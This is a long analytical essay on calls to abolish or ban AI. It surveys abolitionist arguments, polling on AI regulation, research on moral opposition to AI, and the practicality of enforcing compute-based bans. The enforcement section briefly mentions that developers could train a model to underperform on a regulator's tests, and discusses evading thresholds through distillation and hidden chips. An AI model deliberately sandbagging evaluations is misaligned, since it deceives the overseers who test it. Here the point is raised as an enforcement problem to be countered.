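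Pope Leo XIV and Bill Weinberg both compare AI with nuclear technology, but Weinberg refers only to weapons, while the Pope also refers to nuclear energy. In May 2026 the Pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about AI. Presenting it, he said that AI had to be "disarmed", meaning freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". But he also told people not to fear AI and said that, like nuclear energy, it should serve everyone (Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*).

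Weinberg praises much of the encyclical, including its warning that people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire for human relationships. He criticises its acceptance of "genuinely helpful" uses of AI, but considers the call to disarm AI the encyclical's most serious failure. He writes that AI cannot be disarmed "because it is by its very nature a weapon", so the only legitimate demand is "its total elimination".

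The economist Daron Acemoglu also thought the Pope had been too mild, but he wanted more pressure over what companies design AI to do, according to MIT's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026). He had argued in an earlier essay that MIT summarised that AI's effects depend on the choices people make in developing it, whereas Weinberg thinks there is no good version to choose.

Weinberg gives three kinds of reason. The ecological reason is that data centres are using more electricity and water while governments abandon their climate targets. The second is that AI-generated propaganda makes people indifferent to the truth, which helps dictators. The third is that technology companies will merge people with machines and so end humanity as it now exists.

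These reasons vary in strength. Weinberg cites a forecast that data centres powering AI will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, but the International Energy Agency gave that figure for all data centres, and put it at just under 3 per cent of world consumption. That is a serious climate problem, but abolition is not the only way to solve it. The weakest evidence is Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which Weinberg expects to give corporations direct control over people's thoughts. Its implants have so far let paralysed people move a cursor by reading brain signals, which is far from controlling their thoughts.

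He also argues that even if AI is not a weapon by nature, the risk of total domination is too great to accept, "regardless of what seeming social good" it serves. Safety campaigners make a similar case for a halt, but they usually apply it to the most powerful systems. It is hard to see how simpler software, such as a program that translates menus, adds to the risk of domination.

Weinberg's precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021 although none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed it. But the treaty expressly protects the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, such as running power stations and treating cancer with radiation. An equivalent for AI would ban autonomous weapons and perhaps mass surveillance, but allow most civilian uses. In this respect, the Pope's comparison is closer to the treaty than Weinberg's is.

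Weinberg could reply that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. Power stations normally run on uranium that would need much more enrichment to be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference. But a company can use the same language model to summarise medical notes and intercepted messages. This is the best argument for making a ban on AI wider than the nuclear one, but it applies much better to general-purpose models than to a program that can only find tumours.

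Chemical weapons are a better comparison for a technology with many ordinary uses. In 2021 more than 140 AI researchers in Germany asked their government to oppose autonomous weapons and pointed out that most chemists have no interest in building chemical ones. The treaty on chemical weapons bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it allows chlorine for purifying water but not for gassing soldiers. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* argues that the line between beneficial and destructive AI is difficult to maintain. The use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria showed that the line between its uses is also difficult to maintain, but few people conclude from this that chemistry should be abolished.

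### Anti-Tech Resistance

Anti-Tech Resistance, a movement founded in France in 2022, wants to destroy the whole technological system developed since the industrial revolution and return to pre-industrial technology. Its members blocked a cybersecurity event in Rennes in November 2024 because it promoted military and civilian AI. In February 2025 they disrupted a meeting of other AI critics in Paris, whose organisers had invited the city's mayor, Anne Hidalgo. The protesters considered her a supporter of AI.

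The movement takes many of its ideas from Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Its members work openly, through protests, blockades and conferences. Kaczynski argued that organisations compete for power and that those that adopt new technology defeat the rest. On this view, nobody can control the system for long, whoever owns it, so reform is pointless.

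This differs from AI abolition because it treats AI as only one example of the problem. Clean, fair and publicly owned AI would answer many of McQuillan's complaints but hardly any of Kaczynski's. Evidence that AI harms people therefore does little to support the movement's programme. McQuillan also admires cargo bikes and solar panels, which need the factories that Kaczynski opposed, and Tacheva and colleagues celebrate a greenhouse in space. Synthetic fertiliser helps to feed roughly half the world's population, so the collapse of industry would probably kill far more people than AI has harmed.

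### Whether the harm belongs to the technology

The case for abolition depends on the claim that AI's harms would largely remain if someone else owned it or used it for another purpose. A publicly owned data centre would need as much electricity as a private one, and a large neural network would be hard to interpret whoever ran it. McQuillan makes this point about "sovereign AI", the European plan to rely less on American companies, and he is right that European control would not solve these problems. But they are much greater for some systems than for others, and a small program that reads X-rays needs relatively little electricity.

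Banning an AI system may not end the harm if the institution using it stays the same. McQuillan acknowledges that American officials used data to track immigrants and cut off welfare long before Donald Trump's government turned to AI. If a state banned welfare algorithms but kept the same budget, clerks would have to refuse the same number of people. Schneider likewise concludes that the real enemy is the structures of power behind the technology.

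AI still changes what these institutions can do. Scoring a million welfare claimants by hand would take many clerks, some of whom might object or tell a journalist. Software makes the job cheaper and replaces most of the people who could refuse. A technology can therefore favour authoritarian government without making it inevitable. That is a good reason to ban some systems that score or watch people, but not an obvious reason to ban software that predicts the shape of a protein.

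Abolitionists can avoid some of these difficulties by defining AI more broadly. McQuillan calls it an "apparatus" that includes investments, policies and institutions as well as computation. If AI includes its owners, then the harms they cause are harms of AI itself, but this definition can't establish that the same methods would be harmful in a cooperative. According to Schneider, McQuillan does allow in his book that AI could contribute to social change if it replaced "optimization with commonization".

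The philosopher Herbert Marcuse took a similar position decades earlier, arguing that interests of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus", but he thought particular techniques could serve liberation. Like Bender, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubts that AI is a single thing. She calls it "a cover term for a range of technologies", and those technologies may have no common nature to condemn.

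### Medical scans, translation and spam

The texts differ on how much of ordinary life abolition would affect.

| Position | What would end | What would replace it | Software that reads medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| McQuillan | AI as it now exists, including specialised systems | Councils and smaller, shared technology | Rejected |
| Tacheva and colleagues | AI that classifies and governs people | Technology that communities control | Unclear, though healthcare risk scores are a target |
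| Weinberg | All AI | Nothing specified | Covered by "total elimination" |
| Anti-Tech Resistance | Modern industrial technology | Pre-industrial technology | Would end, along with the scanner |

In a letter to Prospect (*Letters*, 2025), McQuillan responded to Acemoglu's proposal for AI models designed for particular fields. He wrote that all neural networks are opaque and produce unreliable predictions, and that AI would not deliver the promised progress on cancer. He sees even specialised AI as an obstacle to a fair transition away from fossil fuels.

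McQuillan had some evidence for this from the pandemic. Researchers built hundreds of AI tools to detect or predict Covid-19, and reviews found that none of them made a real difference. The reviewers blamed poor data and weak research standards, but he thought this explanation overlooked deeper social causes. Results from cancer screening have since favoured the reviewers' explanation. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers than those who didn't, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44 per cent less reading work. Anyone who wants to abolish this software now has to explain why its harms outweigh those earlier diagnoses.

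Weinberg's essay doesn't mention medical scans, translation or spam filters, but "total elimination" would cover all three. He could exempt some of them by defining AI more narrowly, as Marcus does, but he could then no longer claim that the technology has no legitimate use.

Spam filters are the easiest case for McQuillan to allow, because some older ones just count which words appear in unwanted messages and can run on a home computer, without a neural network or a large data centre. Tacheva and colleagues might be warier, since they list social media moderation among the systems that govern people. A spam filter mostly sorts messages rather than people, but it can block a legitimate message without the sender knowing.

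Translation is a much harder case. Modern translation software uses neural networks, and large companies run most of it, so it fails several of McQuillan's tests. But it also lets a refugee describe a pain to a doctor when no interpreter is available. McQuillan wants people to decide about the technologies that affect them, and a council of asylum seekers might well vote to keep translation software. He would then have to choose between their decision and his own view that AI should be abolished.

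## What surveys show the public wants

Pollsters seldom ask people whether they want AI abolished, and more often ask whether it is developing too fast, whether it does more harm than good and whether the government should regulate it more. Most Americans think it is moving too fast and want more regulation, but those answers are consistent with policies ranging from a safety test to a permanent ban. Researchers disagree about whether opponents are weighing harms against benefits or expressing a moral conviction, which affects whether better evidence about AI could change their minds.

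### Speed and harm

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 per cent answered "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026).

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives an almost identical figure for 17–23 February. It reports that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent about right and 2 per cent too slowly. Another 16 per cent were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among Pew's respondents who had an opinion, 75 per cent said too quickly. The similar figures are therefore weak evidence that opinion did not change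 between February and September. In May, 71 per cent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a halt to all training runs, or might only want schools to have time to write rules. The AP-NORC poll gives some indication of what people want. About 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, Ortutay and Sanders reported. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

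Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In an Economist/YouGov poll that month, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). But supporters of the two parties mostly agreed about human control and protecting workers. Thirty-nine per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

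American opinion of AI has become more negative since 2025, but the longer trend is less clear. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent of Americans said AI does more harm than good, and only 9 per cent said it does more good than harm. The share who see more harm was up from 31 per cent in 2025 but about the same as the 40 per cent in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, that share rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

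### How the choice of answers changes the result

In Gallup's figures, the largest group, 52 per cent, thought AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Those who thought it does more harm outnumbered those who thought it does more good by more than four to one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey that offered 1,397 adults a choice between more harm and more good. In their own day-to-day lives, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm and 34 per cent expected more good.

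A writer could accurately cite Quinnipiac's poll to say that most Americans expect harm from AI, or Gallup's to say that most don't think it does more harm than good. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about people's own lives, but much of the gap probably arises because only Gallup offered a middle answer. That option seems to hide more support than opposition, since the share expecting more good is 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Gallup's, while the share expecting more harm is only 16 points higher.

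The same thing happens with bans. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey in which most questions made people choose between two policies, each paired with its strongest objection. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

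Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21 per cent, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17 per cent. The AI Policy Institute calls the ban "outright" in one comparison and "temporary" in the other, though it presents both as the strictest option. About two-fifths of these voters apparently regard a ban as better than no regulation but worse than mandatory standards.

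In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the superintelligence bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, the proposal they considered would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs. Overall, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans.

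This poll is good evidence that a ban on superintelligence doesn't put off voters, including most Republicans, but weaker evidence that they prefer one. Respondents could only support or oppose the whole proposal. Those who wanted mandatory testing without a ban might have felt that opposing it was a vote for no rules. Those who liked only the pause or only the ban had to decide whether the part they liked mattered more than the part they didn't.

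These voters also could not have judged the full bill, because Data for Progress published its results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors published the text. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned prison terms of up to 20 years, or higher if it had used the sponsors' own language. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as a way "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", a goal few people would oppose.

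Events may also have increased support. The AI Policy Institute's survey took place in June, before the July incident with OpenAI's agents and the September warnings of human extinction. But voters in that survey already preferred a ban to no regulation by a wide margin, so these events are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The Miami Herald reported that 68 per cent of respondents in the same June survey supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The same share supported the Sanders and Casar bill, a far more drastic measure. Asking about a single proposal is a poor way to measure how far people want to go, because most people who worry about AI will agree to almost anything that sounds like protection.

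| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Miami Herald on the same survey | A formal review of advanced models before release | 68% support |
| Data for Progress, September (Common Dreams) | A pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
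| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | For AI images or audio in political ads: a ban, disclosure or no regulation | 38% ban, 45% disclosure, 11% no regulation |

Political advertising is the only subject in the table for which people could choose between a ban, a milder rule and no rule. More chose the milder rule, disclosure, than a ban, but 38 per cent still chose a ban, nearly twice the share who preferred banning more powerful systems to setting standards. People may find it easier to support banning a use that has an obvious victim and brings them little benefit.

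Campaigners' own surveys have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In the results, published as *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. They may want a pause now and slow development later, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded cautious. As with the AFL-CIO's poll of workers, the sponsor's interest is a reason to read the questions closely, though it doesn't make the figures false.

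CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from a September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Slowing could mean requiring licences, limiting how fast capabilities grow or having fewer data centres. Together with the June survey, this suggests that the typical American voter favours something like mandatory standards and government approval. Many would accept a pause if Congress offered nothing else.

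### A seven-country experiment

Surveys can also make people choose between whole packages of policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Marketing researchers developed the method to learn how much buyers value each feature of a product.

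Every participant saw pairs of proposed regulations, which differed in up to three ways:

- The purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

One pair might set a national safety regulation written by the government against an international innovation regulation written by technology firms. If a British respondent chooses the government's proposal, that choice alone doesn't show whether she cared about safety, disliked technology firms or wanted Britain to decide for itself. But a computer combined the features at random, so safety appeared equally often alongside each of the other features. Each person judged nine pairs, which gave the researchers about 128,000 choices to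 compare. If people chose safety proposals more often, safety must have been the reason.

People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. With no preference, they would have chosen each kind half the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national regulation, but these gaps were about a quarter as large.

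The preference for safety was similar for proposals on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Left-wing and right-wing participants had similar preferences, while people who thought AI risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that elites, defined as people who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. If politicians mostly talk to elites, they may underestimate how cautious other voters are.

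A conjoint experiment makes it harder for participants to agree with everything, but this one can't establish how many people want a ban, because every proposal was some kind of regulation and participants couldn't choose a pause or a prohibition. They also weren't told about the downsides of safety measures, such as a delay to a useful medical tool. Participants rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so many of them found a regulation to promote innovation acceptable. That would be surprising if most people wanted to get rid of AI.

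### Countries where people like AI more

Americans are unusually negative about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between countries either. In a 25-country survey from 2025, only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, while about half of Americans, Italians and Brazilians were.

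People who like AI can still want governments to regulate it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in China, Britain and the United States were among those who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. But Chinese participants had no statistically clear preference for safety over innovation. They may see regulation partly as a way for the state to guide a useful industry, and some may hesitate to criticise national policy in a survey. Indian participants had a modest preference for safety. Support for regulation was lowest in India and South Africa, but still substantial.

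Public opinion on who should regulate AI also differs by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authorities, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is less able to manage complex technology.

The result on international regulation is awkward for campaigners who want a global pause, which would most need China and the United States to take part. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, but the Chinese preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Fox News (2026) reported a similar result in May, when 51 per cent of American voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted the United States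 to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

### The moralisation study

Polls that count opponents of AI may not show what would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, investigates this question. Better AI should win over people who oppose it because it makes mistakes, but it may make no difference to people who think using AI is wrong in itself.

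Marginal Revolution's blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence* reproduces a summary of a study of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to the summary, the headlines treated AI as a moral issue slightly more than they did genetically modified food or vaccines, two technologies with long histories of moral opposition. Moral framing of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines show how journalists write better than they show what readers think, and an editor may prefer a moral angle because it attracts clicks.

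The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose using AI, and outright opposition ranged from 6 to 44 per cent, depending on the application. But most opponents said they would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity and treat it as a sign of moral conviction.

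Opponents with a moral conviction could therefore be most of the opposition and still a small part of the public. If just over half of each application's opponents had such a conviction, they would be about 3 per cent of Americans for the least opposed application and 22 per cent for the most opposed. Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's doctoral supervisor, stresses that they are a minority, however loud.

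### One attitude or four

The study also found that a single factor, a general tendency to moralise AI, best explained people's moral attitudes to all four applications. People who strongly moralised AI art, for example, also tended to moralise AI companions and legal tools.

The researchers take this as support for the idea that people have a moral intuition about AI in general and then look for reasons to justify it. The summary that Marginal Revolution reproduces is blunter, suggesting that "You're watching someone feel" when they offer three reasons against AI and each fails under mild scrutiny.

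The single factor doesn't establish that. All four applications can run on generative AI, so one good reason could apply to all of them. A novelist who thinks AI companies stole her books has the same complaint about an AI painter, an AI companion and an AI legal assistant. Distrust of the companies would also apply to all four. It would be more revealing to include software that has little in common with a chatbot, such as a program that reads X-rays or predicts protein shapes.

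A single factor is also compatible with very different views of each application, since opposition could range from 6 to 44 per cent even if the same people were always the most hostile. Other surveys also find that views vary by application. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Topline Report* (2026) found that in spring 2026, 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, but only 22 per cent expected this for the creative arts. Many people therefore cannot be classed as simply for or against AI.

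Moral attitudes seem to affect behaviour. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than five in six others do) used AI 42 per cent less. The researchers measured moral conviction up to 573 days before the behaviour, which makes it less likely that people who didn't use AI invented a principle afterwards to explain it. A common cause, such as working in a profession where AI is unpopular, could still explain both.

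### Answering a hypothetical question

Consequence insensitivity depends on what people mean when they answer a hypothetical question. Imagine asking an illustrator who opposes AI art whether she would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. She might say yes for several reasons:

- She accepts that AI art would be safe and beneficial, but thinks that making pictures without human effort is wrong anyway.
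- She doesn't believe that anyone could prove it, and suspects that the proof would come from an AI company.
- She thinks "beneficial" means good for customers, while illustrators would still lose their income.
- She thinks AI companies should have asked permission to train on her pictures, and a benefit to other people doesn't supply it.

Only the first answer is clearly an objection to AI itself. The second is disbelief in the premise, and the third is a judgement about consequences that the question did not cover. The last is a moral conviction, but a licence could satisfy it. Jungherr and colleagues' survey on military AI had a similar problem.

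Psychologists have had this argument about genetically modified food. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 71 per cent of Americans who opposed it wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Edward Royzman and colleagues later replied that ordinary worries about safety and usefulness explained the opposition better.

A question about medical scans shows how hard such answers are to interpret. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked what Americans would rely on "if it were proven" that an AI tool read scans more accurately than a human. Three per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent a human alone and 81 per cent both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as a sign that people have little trust in AI.

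But the 81 per cent may have been logical. A tool can be more accurate than a doctor and still miss some tumours that the doctor would find, so using both could be better than using either alone. The Swedish breast-cancer trial tested radiologists who worked with AI, not AI alone. The 14 per cent are more likely to show consequence insensitivity, though some may want a person who can explain the result or answer for a mistake.

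Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people whether they believed the premise and who would have to prove it. They could also ask one group to imagine AI that is safe and beneficial, and another to imagine AI trained only on licensed work. If the second group softened its opposition much more, many apparent absolutists would turn out to have a fairly specific demand. Researchers could also ask enthusiasts whether they would still support AI if it proved harmful, since some of them probably wouldn't change their minds either.

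Someone who opposed AI mainly because of its errors should find it easy to say that better AI would change their view, but most opponents didn't say this. So the study is still reasonable evidence that many opponents have moral objections, though it is much weaker evidence that nothing could satisfy them.

### Whether moral conviction is a fault

The researchers have also debated whether opponents are wrong to moralise AI. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable. According to Inzlicht's introduction, she then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things, and criticises some of Inzlicht's views.

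People hold many good principles that don't depend on consequences. Most would oppose child labour even if an economist proved it raised national income, and they would think less of someone who kept an open mind about it. An opponent of AI who thinks a machine should never decide to kill someone, or that companies should ask before they copy an artist's work, may hold the same kind of principle, one that evidence of AI's usefulness doesn't refute.

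The stronger criticism is that moral conviction can distort people's judgment of facts. Someone who is sure that AI is wrong may too easily believe that a data centre will drain the town's river, or dismiss a trial in which AI found more cancers. Those beliefs should change with the evidence, even if the moral objection doesn't. Psychologists have also found that people compromise less readily on issues they see as moral. This makes bargaining harder for trade unions that negotiate over AI, because they need members who will accept a partial victory.

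Moral conviction can also help a campaign, because people who merely dislike a product rarely protest against it. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that changing attitudes to AI means addressing moral concerns as well as practical ones. AI companies may therefore persuade these opponents more effectively through consent, payment and accountability than by listing more benefits.

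### Opposition among people who use AI

Americans have become more negative about AI while using it more. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that chatbot use had grown while opinion leaned negative, even among younger adults.

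People can use AI and still mean it when they tell pollsters they want stricter rules for the companies that make it, just as a driver can want speed limits. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly used AI for assignments and tests but was deeply concerned about its effects on children. Refusing to use it herself would make her job harder without protecting many of them.

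The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. People who used AI more often had a better opinion of it, but frequent and infrequent users differed little in their support for regulation.

| | Never used AI in the past month | Used it up to a few times | Used it many times or almost every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative impact on the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
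| Expect a positive impact | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Most of the heaviest users wanted more regulation and no new data centre nearby. Young adults are the clearest case of people who use AI and dislike it. Among those under 30, only 15 per cent had not used AI in the past month, but 47 per cent expected it to have a negative impact. Among people aged 65 and over, 34 per cent had not used it and 30 per cent expected a negative impact.

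Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who never used it rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Summer holidays may explain part of this, because near-daily use fell most among adults under 30. People could also be losing interest, but two surveys four months apart aren't enough to tell.

Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two surveys, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country didn't change significantly. Most of the same people answered both times, so a different sample can't easily explain the rise. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use, but the only other reason the pollsters offered was noise, and they offered none about AI itself.

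Widespread use of AI is a bigger problem for abolitionists than for people who want regulation. Some users have no real choice, because an employer requires AI or a search engine adds it to every result. But most people who ask a chatbot questions out of curiosity do so voluntarily, and a law against all AI would take chatbots away from them.

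## Whether a ban could be enforced, and what it would cost

A ban on AI can fail even if it is popular. Regulators have to know which systems it covers and find the people who break it. If other countries keep developing AI, the ban may only move the danger abroad, and voters may lose patience once they notice what they are giving up. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research but accept that governments would have to stay willing to enforce it for years.

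Licensing developers, like a ban, requires definitions and inspectors. But licensing gives companies that hope for approval a reason to show their models to the regulator. Companies that can never get approval have a reason to hide their models, so people who prefer regulation to prohibition can argue that a ban makes inspection harder.

### Computing power, capability or use

The easiest way to define a banned system is by the computing power used to train it. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, so a regulator can stop the run before the system exists. Senate bill S. 2938 defines advanced AI as a system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Congress Docket. That is ten times the threshold for the pause in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill.

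Developers can get around a computing threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers (distillation). They can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which often improves the answers without further training. The threshold can also cover too much, since a very large weather model could exceed it without being able to hold a conversation.

A ban defined by capability would be closer to what people fear, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. By then it may already be dangerous or stolen. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the regulator's tests. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI, proposes keeping some tests private and retraining models on the tested tasks to reveal hidden abilities. A loose definition of capability can also cover too much, as the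 argument over OpenAI's Astra showed.

A ban on particular uses leaves harmless uses alone, but companies can evade it by relabelling a product, for example by selling a therapy chatbot as a "wellness" companion. Such a ban also lets development continue. Sterri and Skjelbred think investors would keep funding research under a ban on deployment while trying to get around the ban or turn the public against it. When the ban ended, companies might suddenly release much more powerful systems. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prevent superintelligence, but not for a city that only wants to stop its police from using facial recognition.

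The AI Futures Project would also regulate how companies divide their computing power. In one version, at least 70 per cent would go to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its products would be funding research that its competitors could copy. A rule reserving all computing power for customers would amount to a pause.

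### How a fixed threshold weakens

A fixed computing threshold weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because it considers the resulting systems too dangerous. If the eight-month trend continues, the computation needed to build an equally capable system after *t* months is:

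10²⁶ × (½)^(*t*/8)

After two years, the computation a developer needs has halved three times, to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the limit. After four years, it is about 1.6 × 10²⁴, less than 2 per cent of the limit. The developer could legally build the system that Congress wanted to stop.

The estimate is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving. After four years, the developer would need about 9 per cent of the limit if each halving took 14 months, and about 0.1 per cent if each took 5. Their data ended in 2023, before AI did much of the research at leading companies, so progress may be faster now.

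Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but at the eight-month rate they would have to cut it by almost two-thirds every year to keep covering the same abilities. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, but Congress has to approve it, which could easily take longer than a year. Each cut would also affect more universities and small companies. Stop AI's proposed limit of 10¹² operations would hardly ever need updating because it would cover almost every useful neural network from the start.

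### Finding a large training run

Large training runs are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations and would draw around 150 megawatts, three times the threshold for New York's data-centre moratorium. The developer would need a building, a grid connection and chips from one of very few suppliers, all of which leave records.

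Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a U.S. Senate committee that companies were gathering hundreds of thousands of AI chips and would soon gather millions. An earlier Senate bill covers data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. There are few enough sites of this size for a government to keep a list of them.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have extensive access inside each company, and METR has already had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. With harsh enough penalties, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could order its own companies to pause immediately with little preparation. That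 seems plausible, because a secret training run at a large company would involve many employees, any of whom could report it.

Rival governments would be harder to inspect. They could build secret data centres, tamper with monitoring equipment or buy chips through front companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper end of that range would be more than enough for the training run above, although the chips went to many different buyers.

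The AI Futures Project calls chips outside any monitoring agreement "dark compute". It wants governments to develop hardware for checking one another's data centres, such as devices that monitor network traffic. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so their traffic helps reveal what they are doing. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, which suggests existing ones are inadequate.

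Greater efficiency also makes training runs easier to hide. After four years of the eight-month trend, a developer would need only about 1,600 H100s to train a match for the original system in a month. Those chips would use roughly as much power as one or two large supermarkets, so inspectors could no longer rely on looking for a huge building.

### Finding a model on a laptop

A downloaded model doesn't need a data centre. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Once someone has downloaded it, they can use it offline and copy it to a memory stick in minutes. A government could order websites to remove the file, but to find existing copies it would have to search people's computers or make manufacturers monitor them. Record companies sued thousands of people for sharing music files in the 2000s and never eliminated the copies.

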